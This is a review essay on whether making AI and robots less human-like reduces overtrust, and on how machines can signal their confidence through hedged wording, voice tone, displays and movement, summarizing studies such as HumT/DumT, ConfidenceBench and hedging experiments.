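Some human-like features are hard to remove. Abercrombie and colleagues note that people assigned a gender even to Q, a synthetic voice designed to be genderless. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries chat for about four minutes with GPT-4o, which was instructed not to pass itself off as human. Almost 68% still found it somewhat or completely human-like. When the researchers asked what had made it seem human-like or not, 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed and 24% how well the chatbot understood their point of view. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness or warmth. A maker can drop a name or an emoji, but making a chatbot worse at following a conversation also makes it less useful.

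For *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025), Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues asked 350 Americans to rewrite a total of 700 chatbot replies so that they seemed less human. At least one person found something human-like in about 80% of the replies. From the rewrites and earlier papers, the researchers compiled 28 techniques for making text less human-like, 13 of which the earlier papers had not mentioned. Few of the techniques are backed by evidence. Of 11 earlier papers that proposed changes to a system's wording, only five had tested whether the changes made it seem less human.

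The rewrites also show how removing human-like language can backfire. One person changed a chatbot's claim that it was "a young teenager" from 2008 to 2012 to say "a young AI" instead, which still gives it a childhood. More seriously, some people deleted words such as "maybe" and "I think" because they saw doubt as human. If the system is unsure, deleting these words makes its reply more misleading. Other people added such words to stop a chatbot from stating an opinion as fact.

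Participants also saw mistakes as human, and corrected them to make replies more machine-like. If people expect machines to be error-free, a colder, more mechanical style could make a wrong answer more believable.

### Why some researchers want less human machines

Abercrombie and colleagues argue for less human-like machines because people so readily see a person in them. They compare a system's human-like cues to the marks in a portrait, which form a face only when combined. Trust grows with the number of cues, whether or not the system is reliable. They cite research by Chiesurin and others in which overly natural-sounding replies led people to place unjustified trust in the facts they were given. Some people are at greater risk, and children, for example, have overestimated Alexa's intelligence.

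They object to "gratuitous" human-likeness, meaning cues that the task doesn't need. Shouting at a robot vacuum cleaner does no harm, in their view, but they worry more about systems sold as empathetic or all-knowing. They accept that people will sometimes see a person in a machine whatever designers do, and that makers have a commercial reason to encourage it, because human-like systems keep users engaged.

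Milford, Herger and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting xenomorphic patient-facing AIs*, argue that medical AI that talks to patients should be "xenomorphic", or deliberately alien. It might have four arms, three eyes and scaly skin, and speak fluently in a voice that is clearly not human.

Milford and colleagues reach this proposal by showing how badly the opposite approach could turn out. A maker could combine psychologists' findings about which faces people trust into one ideal doctor. Milford's team had ChatGPT draw this doctor, a smiling woman with brown eyes and a high brow-ridge, called "Prof. Dr. Medical AI". Giving everyone the same face would ignore cultural differences and entrench bias. Matching the face to each patient's age and ethnicity without asking could seem manipulative. Letting patients choose would respect their wishes, but they might choose a doctor dressed as a clown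 and then not follow its advice.

Their deeper argument is that medicine should help restore a person's sense of being whole, which illness assaults, and that only another human being, who also faces illness and death, can fully do this. So a machine that imitates a doctor is being put in a role it can't fill. A machine that seems alien could offer a different kind of relationship, as therapy dogs do, without seeming to replace the doctor.

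The paper presents no data, and its proposal may not cure overtrust. Milford and colleagues hope that patients will come to trust the alien and take comfort in it, but a patient who trusts it might also believe its wrong answers. Their argument from the uncanny valley is also weaker than they suggest, because that effect mainly concerns figures that look almost human. A simple cartoon face would avoid it without scales or extra arms. They acknowledge that some patients might see the alien as a monster, and that patients might still use an alien AI when a human doctor is available.

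Schneier and Raghavan (2025), in *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic*, propose the smaller change of passing the voice of every talking AI and robot through a ring modulator, a device once used in film and television to make actors sound like robots. It multiplies the voice by a steady low tone, which creates a metallic buzz by adding new frequencies on either side of each original one. A 30-hertz tone, for example, adds frequencies of 170 and 230 hertz to a 200-hertz part of the voice. Schneier and Raghavan suggest a tone between 30 and 80 hertz at a strength of at least 20%. The Daleks in the 1960s television series *Doctor Who* used about 30 hertz.

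The effect works in any language and on a clip as short as a second, and it takes little enough computation to apply during a live call. Unlike a spoken notice, it doesn't take up the listener's time, and someone who joins the call halfway through will still hear it. Schneier and Raghavan expect scammers to ignore the rule, but think that most AI speech will come from large companies that could follow it.

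Schneier and Raghavan say the buzz doesn't make speech harder to understand, but they offer sample clips and no listening test. Any loss of clarity might be small, since the Acoustical Society of America's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices* (2026) reports that AI copies of people's voices are easier to follow in noisy places than the originals. Nobody has shown how much the buzz would reduce that advantage. One reader who commented on their essay found such voices grating.

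A buzz in the voice, like a label, would only identify the speaker as a machine. It would sound the same whether the answer was right or wrong. In the German self-diagnosis experiment, people deferred to a plainly mechanical voice about as often as to a natural one.

### Training a model to sound less like a person

The fullest test of removal in text is by Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*. They first needed a way to measure how human a text sounds, so they used GPT-2, an older language model, to estimate how likely the text is to follow "He said" or "She said" compared with "It said":

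HumT = log [(P("He said" + text) + P("She said" + text)) ÷ P("It said" + text)]

P is the probability that the model gives to the words in the first 300 characters of the text. "Hello!" scores above zero because it comes from people far more often than from things, while a line of computer code scores below zero. Four people who judged samples by hand broadly agreed with the scores.

Chatbot replies with higher human-likeness scores also tended to use language typical of someone close to the listener (a correlation of 0.87) and of someone with low social status (−0.80 with status). The correlations with femininity (0.47) and warmth (0.45) were weaker. The researchers calculated these other scores with the same model and similar phrases, such as "My friend said" against "The stranger said", so part of the overlap may come from the method.

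They then looked at five collections, over 400,000 examples in all, that recorded which of two replies was preferred. People made the choices in four collections, and an AI model made them in the fifth. The preferred replies were less human-like on average in every collection, but the largest gap was only about 4%. Greetings were a possible exception, as people seemed to prefer slightly more human-like ones.

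These choices may have had little to do with tone. The two replies in a pair often came from different models, and a weaker model may be both chattier and less useful. When a user asked how to make some code run asynchronously, for example, the losing reply was "No problem, I can help you with that!" and the winning one listed ways to do it. Most people would choose the second reply no matter how human it sounded.

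To produce a less human-like model, Cheng and colleagues drew on three such collections for 500 pairs in which the preferred reply was also the less human-like one. They retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to favour the preferred replies, and called the method DumT. For comparison, they retrained another copy on 500 random preference pairs. The DumT model sounded less human than both the original and the comparison copy.

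Human judges compared the DumT model's answers to 500 prompts with the original model's. The researchers chose prompts where the DumT answer was noticeably plainer, which was true of about 30% of their test set. The judges preferred the DumT answer for 40% of prompts and the original for 36%. In a study this size, that result is consistent with anything from a 4-point advantage for the original to a 12-point advantage for DumT. Judges who liked the original called it "friendly" and "engaging". Those who liked DumT said it was less wordy, and some disliked an AI that claimed to be sorry.

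It is harder to tell whether the model became less helpful. On RewardBench, a test of whether a model favours the better of two answers, DumT beat the original model overall but did worse on ordinary chat. The comparison copy did about as well as DumT, so the gain probably came from the extra training rather than the plainer tone. In one of the mathematics sets, "I" appears in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones, so a model that has learned to avoid "I" can pick the right answer there without any mathematical ability. Cheng and colleagues did not test whether readers of the plainer answers noticed more errors.

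### Does a plainer machine help people catch errors?

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested human-like design on 2,400 people in six countries. The plainest version of their chatbot gave brief, factual replies beside a robot emoji. The most human-like version had a local first name, chatty language, uneven response times and a warm, curious manner.

The most human-like version scored about 0.39 points higher than the plainest for human-likeness on a five-point scale, and people wrote more messages to it. It did not seem more intelligent or competent. In a game where participants chose how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot, they entrusted practically the same amount to both versions, and the data rule out more than a small difference. Moving from the most human-like version to the plainest would therefore reduce engagement somewhat without changing trust, at least on average.

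Averages may hide differences between countries. Human-like design raised reported trust in Brazil, while the version with human-like looks and a factual manner lowered it in Japan. Only about 100 people per country used each version, so these results are tentative. The conversations were about everyday topics such as food, and entrusting points to a chatbot is different from believing its answers.

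People's stated wishes also seem to conflict with the choices that Cheng and colleagues analysed. After the first set of chats, 76% of participants said they would like a more human-like AI. But if they took "human-like" to mean that a conversation flows well, they could want more of that and still find "Happy to help!" irritating.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 people answer six quiz questions, such as which country has the most forest per person, with either a warm or a neutral chatbot. The chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on three. People could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. They agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm.

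This experiment is the most direct evidence that removing a cue can protect people from errors. The protection did not seem to come from extra checking, because whether people checked depended mainly on the person. Some participants checked everything, and others never checked. The neutral chatbot presumably made people less inclined to accept a doubtful answer, although the experiment can't show why.

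The voice that gives advice can matter in other ways. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025) showed 61 community health workers in rural India mock-ups of chatbots that gave the same advice in four styles. One was a plain robot that stated the facts. The other three quoted what most local health workers do, told a story about a named colleague, or spoke for the health department. Half of the pieces of advice were wrong, and the workers said whether they would follow each one.

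The health workers liked the storytelling chatbot best, with odds of preferring it about seven times those for the plain robot, but they also tended to trust it when it was wrong. The official style was the least popular, but it led workers to pause and cross-check, and the researchers credit it with better-calibrated trust. It may have stood out for calibration, rather than the plain robot, because health workers know what official guidance sounds like and notice when something doesn't fit. The study included only about 30 decisions about wrong advice per style, and a real product could not honestly quote an invented colleague.

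In these experiments, removing human-like features reliably made a machine seem less human and often made it less engaging, but it helped people notice mistakes much less reliably. Replacing "I" or flattening the voice made little difference in the experiments on speech. Even the non-humanoid guide robot in the virtual emergency led almost half of its followers towards danger. The case for removing warmth is the strongest, because a warm manner made people agree with more wrong answers, and training models to be warm made some of them wrong more often. Makers who want people to accept fewer errors should probably cut sympathy and flattery before changing pronouns.

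### What a plain machine can cost

Removing human-like cues can also make people ignore good advice. A health worker who distrusts a correct chatbot may miss a referral for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that missing such a referral can have severe consequences. In the quiz experiment, the people who checked everything spent effort confirming answers that were often right, partly because they wrongly assumed that the questions were too hard for the chatbot.

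Making an assistant's manner plainer could easily do more harm than good. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assistant gets 90 of 100 answers right, and that rejecting a right answer is as harmful as accepting a wrong one. If a plainer manner makes people reject 10 percentage points more of the wrong answers, it prevents one mistake. If it also makes them reject 2 points more of the right answers, they lose 1.8 right answers. With this assistant, the plainer manner helps only if it lowers acceptance of wrong answers by more than nine times as many percentage points as acceptance of right ones. With an assistant that is right half the time, like the quiz chatbot, it helps if it lowers acceptance of wrong answers by any more than acceptance of right ones. An experiment whose chatbot is wrong half the time is therefore a favourable test of removing human-like features.

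A system can also only help people who are willing to use it. *Factors Influencing the Acceptability, Acceptance, and Adoption of Conversational Agents*, a review of research on healthcare chatbots and similar systems, found that human-like qualities were a critical influence on acceptance in 49 of 73 studies of patients. Patients wanted these systems to be caring, honest and funny, and some worried that a system without empathy wouldn't understand emotional problems. The healthcare chatbot experiment on human-like wording also links trust to patients sharing more information.

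Low trust can also sustain itself because, as Pagliarani and colleagues describe, people who expect little of a robot use it less and never find out what it can do. The researchers consider overestimating a robot more dangerous, since it can lead to unexpected physical contact, while underestimating it leaves useful abilities unused.

A robot meant to comfort people needs a suitable manner as well as facts, but that manner need not be human. Milford and colleagues cite PARO, a robotic seal for people with dementia, as an example of a robotic animal in healthcare. PARO has no human face or speech, and it can comfort people without giving the impression that it knows about medicines.

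### Fitting the form to the job

A middle position is to keep only the human-like cues that suit a machine's task. Jennifer Goetz, Sara Kiesler and Aaron Powers tested this idea in 2003, in *Matching robot appearance and behavior to tasks to improve human-robot cooperation*. People preferred more human-like robots for jobs that call for social skills, and complied more with a robot whose manner suited the seriousness of the task.

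Both results concern whether people accept the robot, but neither shows that they accept it only when it is right. A suitably serious robot nurse may persuade more patients to take the tablets it brings, even when they are the wrong ones.

Pagliarani and colleagues develop the idea into a goal they call perceptual alignment, meaning that people correctly infer what a robot can do, how reliable it is and what role it should have. They criticise the use of soft fabrics, expressive faces and carefully edited videos to win trust in home robots before anyone has seen the robots work. Research they cite found that cuteness makes robot faces seem more trustworthy, and one paper describes cuteness as a dark pattern.

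They advise makers to show people the conditions in which the robot fails if they expect too much of it, and to demonstrate what it can do if they expect too little. They also suggest planned first sessions in which owners experience the robot's limits before using it alone. They note that drivers of partly automated cars now often learn the system's limits by watching it fail on the road.

Pagliarani and colleagues also suggest how to measure a mismatch. In their example, a humanoid with soft arms hands a cup of water to an elderly hospital patient. Evaluators would compare how hard the patient expects the arms to press with how hard they do press, and report overestimates and underestimates separately. They would also record behaviour, such as whether the patient pulls away. These measurements would show whether a softer-looking arm corrects the patient's expectations or just makes them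 more pleasant. The method is part of a research agenda, and Pagliarani and colleagues have not tested it.

Other recent work also looks for alternatives to removing every human-like feature. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (2026) includes a proposal to assess each feature case by case, considering how vulnerable the users are and testing for harm before release. Designers would then remove or redesign the features that prove harmful. In *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, Cheng and Murthy (2026) argue that designers rely too heavily on the metaphor of a person, and they set out a spectrum of other metaphors for language models.

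Even a form that fits the task can't show a change in reliability, because the body stays the same. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that a robot's software may improve while its owner still expects it to perform as it did in the first session, or its parts may wear out while a long run without accidents makes the owner more confident.

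## Can a machine show how sure it is in words, tone and movement?

A confidence signal is any word, tone, display or movement by which a system shows how sure it is. Unlike a fixed warning, it changes from answer to answer. An assistant might say "I'm not sure" before one reply and not before the next, a screen might put a percentage beside a diagnosis, and a robot arm might slow down over an object it has trouble identifying. If the signal is accurate, people can trust the doubtful answers less without trusting the others less.

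Expressing confidence helps users only if four things go right: the system accurately estimates how likely its answer is to be right, the signal conveys that estimate, the user understands the signal, and the user then does something better than accept the answer. Failures at each step compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a voice assistant gives 100 wrong answers and assigns low confidence to 70 of them. It hedges aloud on 56 of those, the listener notices the hedge in 42 cases, and in half of those the listener finds the right answer elsewhere. The listener corrects only 21 of the 100 errors, although no step fails more than half the time.

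### Calibrated confidence and how to measure it

Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. This is a property of the system, whereas calibrated trust is a property of the user. The usual measure of how far a system falls short is expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

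Expected calibration error = sum over all groups of (answers in the group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

Here is an invented assistant that answers 100 questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 10 points |
| 40% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 10 points |

The assistant's expected calibration error is 0.5 × 15 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 12.5 points. It is too sure of most of its answers and not sure enough of the 20 it rates lowest.

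The calibration error depends on how researchers group the answers. If they merge the bottom two rows, the combined group has an average confidence of 58% and 56% of its answers are right, so the error falls to 8.5 points although no answer has changed. The measure also doesn't reflect whether the assistant is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. This assistant gets 68% of its answers right, so if it said "68%" every time, its calibration error would be zero, but its confidence wouldn't help users tell which answers to doubt.

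The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower is better, and both better calibration and better separation of right answers from wrong ones reduce the score. The invented assistant's Brier score is 0.218, the same as if it had said "68%" every time, because its poor calibration cancels out the benefit of varying its confidence.

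### Do current systems estimate their own errors well?

In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 language models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each, and had them give a probability with every answer. Some questions tested spatial reasoning or precise arithmetic. Others asked for an exact word from a well-known book, or for facts that a model could not look up, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

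Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, both with a Brier score of 0.103. The paper stresses that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated, but the two scores are the same to three decimal places. A single human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367, even though it was newer than several models that beat it.

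Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score a system would get by guessing among the four options and saying "25%" each time. A perfectly calibrated model can score worse than this. One that was right half the time and always said "50%" would score 0.25, despite answering more questions correctly than the guesser. But no perfectly calibrated system can be expected to score above 0.25, so Flash-Lite's 0.367 does show poor calibration. Nearly all of its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or above 80%. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models did not always beat older ones, so a maker can't assume that an update has improved a system's confidence estimates.

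Some of the error arises when a model puts its internal estimate into words. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity contains a well-calibrated signal of whether its answer is right, but that the confidence it states follows an almost unrelated pattern of activity. When the researchers read the internal signal and adjusted the model so that its stated confidence matched, calibration improved four- to sevenfold. This helps companies that build models, but a firm that only rents access to one usually can't read or adjust its internal activity, and has to work with whatever confidence the model states.

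Systems that listen can also err by mishearing the question or the sound it concerns. Kuan, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Walking Through Uncertainty*, compared five ways of estimating uncertainty in three fairly small models that take audio as input. One of them, semantic entropy, involves asking the model the same question ten times and grouping the answers by meaning. The more the answers scatter over different meanings, the higher the uncertainty. Another method is to ask the model whether the audio supports its answer.

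On general tests of understanding and reasoning about audio, these two methods separated right answers from wrong ones better than the more common approach, which uses only the probability the model assigned to its own wording. The advantage was unstable on tests that invited the models to report sounds that weren't there or to answer unanswerable questions, which is when listeners most need a confidence signal. Asking ten times would also slow a live conversation, unless the system could produce the extra answers in parallel.

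### What people hear in "I'm not sure"

People can't see a model's internal estimate of how likely it is to be right, so they judge from its language. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of that information is lost. In its experiments, 301 Americans each read a language model's explanations of its answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers took the model's own estimate from the probabilities it assigned to its possible answers.

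The models' internal estimates separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations managed only 0.59 to 0.60. They also overestimated how often the models were right, but so would someone who knew how the models usually performed, because the researchers had chosen questions evenly across confidence levels and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. The AUC isn't open to the same objection, since a general impression of a model doesn't help anyone tell which of its answers to doubt.

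Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models' explanations sound surer than they should. Companies train models on people's preferences, and people prefer detailed answers. A model that has already produced an answer may also generate whatever text best fits it, much as people convince themselves a choice was right after making it.

The researchers then rewrote the explanations to begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's estimates rose with each step. Longer explanations also raised their estimates, but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones better. This was a calculation on existing data, and nobody in the experiment used an assistant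 whose hedges they could learn to rely on over time.

People don't hear these phrases as evenly spaced steps. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer after various openings:

| Opening of the answer | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
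| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the published rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could easily be chance. The drop to 4% is far too large to be chance, and it shows that a hedge can lower trust too far. If a system is right 40% of the time when it says "I'm not sure, maybe it's", someone who would otherwise guess blindly among four options should still take its answer, because a blind guess would be right only 25% of the time.

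### Does it matter who is unsure?

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how hedges affect decisions. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them all search the web. Three groups also saw replies from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on the other four, while a fourth group had no AI. The first group saw replies without hedges. In the second, half of the replies began with a personal hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and in the third, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

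People who saw personal hedges agreed with the system less often than those who saw plain replies (74.8% against 80.9%) and gave more correct answers (72.8% against 63.9%). Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, but these could have been due to chance. The two kinds of hedge did not differ reliably in agreement or accuracy. People without AI gave the most correct answers (74.2%), which is unsurprising since the AI was wrong half the time.

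The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a right answer was as likely to carry one as a wrong answer. Their exploratory breakdown shows how often people answered correctly in each case:

| | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal hedges | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal hedges | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

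The impersonal hedge had more effect on the answers that contained it. The personal hedge's advantage came largely from the system's wrong answers that had no hedge. On those, people in the personal-hedge group answered correctly 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. Hearing "I'm not sure" a few times seems to have made people warier of the whole system. They were also less willing to use it again (2.91 out of 5, against 3.25 with plain replies and 3.36 with impersonal hedges).

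If this pattern holds up, the personal hedge acts more like a general warning, and the impersonal one is the better confidence signal because it casts doubt only on the answer it accompanies. People's explanations for the hedges fit this pattern. Those who saw personal hedges were more likely to blame the AI's own limitations (20.7% against 7.4%), while those who saw impersonal ones more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question. However, the breakdown uses four questions of each type, and the margins of error are wide.

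Hedging at random can also lower people's accuracy. In these figures, the personal hedge lowered accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong, so random use would do harm on a system that is right more than about 74% of the time. For the impersonal hedge, the break-even point is about 57%. Most assistants do better than that on everyday questions, so a maker who wants to hedge needs confidence estimates good enough to put the hedges mainly on the wrong answers.

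A few participants thought the system hedged to avoid liability, and one thought it was trying to seem more human. Anyone who believes "I'm not sure" is a legal formality has no reason to treat it as information about the answer.

### A doubtful sentence in a sure voice

Speech conveys certainty through tone as well as words. *From Delays to Densities* (2024), a study of how people take in uncertain data through speech, text and charts, summarises earlier research on this. People who feel sure tend to speak faster and louder, with fewer and shorter pauses. Listeners judge confidence by much the same cues, and also hear low or falling pitch as a sign of it.

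The same cues work when a machine speaks. In *Where's the uh, hesitation?*, Kirkland, Lameris and colleagues (2022) used synthetic speech to control speed, pitch and the position of an "uh" separately. Faster and lower-pitched speech sounded more confident. According to a 2023 review, *Fillers in Spoken Language Understanding*, sentences in this experiment sounded surest without an "uh" and least sure with one in the middle.

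A maker could therefore give a voice a doubtful tone when the system's estimate is low. The default is closer to the opposite. *OSynth* (2026), a test of how well AI understands meetings, used cloned voices to generate speech and then compared the results with the recordings they copied:

| | Original recordings | Cloned voices |
|---|---|---|
| Words per minute while speaking | 134.5 | 180.9 |
| Share of time spent in pauses | 47.9% | 18.9% |
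| Pauses longer than a fifth of a second, per minute | 44.5 | 15.6 |

The cloned voices speak faster and pause far less, and listeners hear both as signs of confidence. A copy of someone's voice may therefore sound surer than the person does. The researchers measured only pace, not how confident the voices sounded, and they expect the difference to shrink as the technology improves.

The result could be an assistant that says "I'm not certain, but I think the limit is two tablets" in a newsreader's brisk tone, so that the wording signals doubt while the delivery signals confidence. It is unclear which signal listeners would follow. *From Delays to Densities* points out that most earlier studies asked how sure a *speaker* sounded, not how certain the listener thought the information was. An experiment could settle this by combining sure and unsure wording with sure and unsure delivery, and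 counting how often people act on right and wrong answers in each of the four combinations.

Tone is also a less precise signal than words, partly because listeners' reactions depend on whose voice it is. *Voicing Uncertainty* (2024) cites research that found slow, high-pitched speech more persuasive in women's voices and fast, low-pitched speech more persuasive in men's. It also mentions studies in which people heard speakers with a standard southern British accent as more confident than speakers of other dialects. A machine with that accent would sound more confident regardless of its answers, so listeners would have to compare its tone with how the same voice usually sounds. Pauses are ambiguous too, since a listener may attribute them to a slow connection.

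Designers often use these cues for purposes other than showing how sure a machine is. *Fillers in Spoken Language Understanding* describes an animated agent that said "uh" and "um" to seem more natural. The human-like voice that Röthlingshöfer and colleagues used said "ähm" whether or not there was reason for doubt. Designers have to choose between using hesitation to sound natural and using it to show doubt, because an "um" that appears at random is useless as a confidence signal and may teach listeners to ignore a later one that means something.

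### Displays and hesitant robots

A display can show a number or a trend continuously, which suits people who supervise a machine. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006) tested such a display with 30 flight instructors in a moving flight simulator. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can both make an aircraft stall, but they call for opposite recoveries, so acting on a wrong diagnosis is dangerous. The pilots flew 28 approaches with a decision aid that helped them detect and handle icing. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, and the others also saw its confidence, updated throughout the flight. The pilots with the updated display had fewer stalls, were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and judged the aid's accuracy better.

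The display affects behaviour in other settings too, sometimes without affecting trust. Munjal Desai and colleagues (2013) had people operate a remote robot whose reliability dropped during the run. The operators could choose how much control to leave to the robot. Feedback about its confidence changed how they divided control, regardless of how much they said they trusted it. The researchers also asked about trust repeatedly during the run. Early failures lowered it, but answers to a questionnaire at the end showed little of this loss.

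Kim and colleagues mention other displays that helped. In one study, charts showing the range of likely house prices made people slow down and think more analytically. In another, a numerical confidence score improved people's performance on text classification and question answering. A music recommender that showed its confidence in words and colours gained the most trust when the signal was accurate, without encouraging people to rely on it too much.

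Robots can also show confidence through movement. In *Expressive Robot Motion Timing* (2017), Allan Zhou and colleagues changed the timing of a robot arm's motion but kept its path the same. People judged both the robot's confidence and the weight of the object it was carrying from the timing, so slowness is an ambiguous sign of doubt. A robot that lifts a glass slowly may look unsure of its grip, or the glass may look heavy. Hesitation can also mean politeness. AJung Moon and colleagues had a robot arm copy the way people's hands falter when two people reach for the same thing. In that case, the hesitation signals that the robot is giving way, not that it might be wrong.

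A robot that is unsure can avoid this ambiguity by asking. *Robots That Ask for Help* (2023), by Allen Ren and colleagues, gives a method for deciding when. It works in steps:

1. Engineers collect example scenes in which they know the right action, and record how much confidence the robot's language model gives to that action.
2. They set a threshold just low enough for the right action to clear it in a chosen share of scenes, such as 90%.
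3. In use, the robot lists the possible actions and keeps every one that clears the threshold.
4. If exactly one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

Suppose the threshold is 20% and someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave. The model gives 40% to a metal bowl on the counter and 50% to a plastic one. Both clear the threshold, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. As long as new scenes resemble the examples, the right action will be on the shortlist about 90% of the time. This holds even if the model's confidence is poorly calibrated, though the shortlists will be longer and the robot will ask more questions. The person also doesn't have to interpret a tone or a percentage. But asking helps only when the person knows the answer. They know which bowl they meant, but probably not which of two similar tablets is the right one.

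### A cue that appears only when someone relies too much

People may stop noticing a signal that is always present. Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada (2020) proposed a method called adaptive trust calibration, in which the system watches what the user does and steps in only when the user seems to trust it too much. They define trust as the user's estimate of the system's chance of doing the task correctly. The system can't observe this estimate directly, so it infers it from the user's behavior, the user's own chance of doing the task correctly, and the system's current chance.

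1. The system estimates its own current chance of success. Suppose fog has cut it to 50%.
2. It estimates the user's chance of success by hand, say 75%.
3. It observes the choice. Suppose the user leaves the task to the automation.
4. It infers the user's trust. Someone who wants the best result would choose the automation only if they expected it to succeed more than 75% of the time.
5. It compares that figure with its own reliability. Trust above 75% in a system that is right 50% of the time is overtrust.
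6. It issues a cue that prompts the user to think again.

The same logic detects undertrust when the user does a task by hand that the automation would do better. If the user relies on automation that does the task better, the method detects nothing, even if the user wrongly believes that the automation never fails. That gap is sensible because the overtrust isn't yet leading to a bad choice.

Okamura and Yamada tested the method online with 116 people, who used a simulated drone to inspect roads for potholes. At each point, people chose between their own inspection and the drone's automatic one, which became less reliable in some weather. Simple cues given when the method detected overtrust significantly improved people's calibration.

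The inference in step 4 is the weak point. People leave tasks to a machine for reasons other than trust, such as tiredness or boredom, and the method would classify those choices as overtrust. Prompting those people might also be useful, but a message about the drone's reliability wouldn't address their reason. The method also needs good estimates for steps 1 and 2. A simulator can supply them, but a voice assistant rarely has a good estimate of how well its user would answer a tax question alone. It also can't easily detect what the user does with the answer, unless the user then asks it to act on that answer, for example by placing an order or setting a reminder.

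### When better-placed trust doesn't improve decisions

Even a signal that people understand may not help them decide better. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict from eight facts, such as age and occupation, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice rounds, each participant completed 40 trials. In each trial, they made a prediction, saw information from an AI model, and chose between their own prediction and the model's. Half of the participants saw the model's confidence, which was well calibrated and expressed as how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people.

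The signal helped people calibrate their trust. With it, they switched to the model's prediction much more often when the model was over 80% confident, whereas without it they switched about equally often at every confidence level. This held even for people who had to hand over the decision without seeing the model's prediction. However, people's final decisions did not become reliably more accurate. Another nine people saw a chart of how each fact had influenced the prediction, which affected neither their trust calibration nor their accuracy.

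Zhang and colleagues suggest that people and the model found the same cases hard. On average, people were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model did better at every confidence level. The model was therefore right in most of their disagreements, even when its confidence was low, so the best policy was to follow it every time. A low score correctly indicated that the model might be wrong, but people had no better answer of their own. People rightly switched to the model's answer when its score was high, but they seldom disagreed with it in those cases.

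Suppose a model is right on 95% of the 50 cases where it is confident and 55% of the 50 where it isn't, which makes 75 right out of 100. A display of its confidence won't help a person who is right on only half of the doubtful cases, because the model already does better on them. A person who is right on 70% of them can use the display to take over whenever the model's confidence is low, which raises the total to an average of 82.5.

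Steyvers and colleagues found the same limit with language models. On the multiple-choice questions, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matching the wording to the model's confidence made people better at judging the model, but not at answering the questions.

People also compare the machine's confidence with their own, which may be misplaced. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time, but they were right only 49.8% of the time after seeing its predictions. If the AI was about as accurate on these questions as it had been before, they would have done far better by always agreeing with it. Each extra point of confidence in their first answer cut the odds that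 they would adopt a conflicting recommendation by about 42%. Explanations did not raise their accuracy (48.8%).

Where signals of uncertainty improved results, people had something else to turn to. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots could feel how the aircraft responded and try the opposite recovery. Kim's participants could search the web, and when the hedges were personal, they reported doing so more often for hedged answers than for plain ones (34.1% against 23.0%). An uncertain answer on a screen can include a link to a source. A smart speaker that says "I'm not sure" to someone cooking with wet hands gives them no easy way to resolve the doubt, so it would also have to offer a next step, such as reading out a second source or sending the question to a pharmacist.

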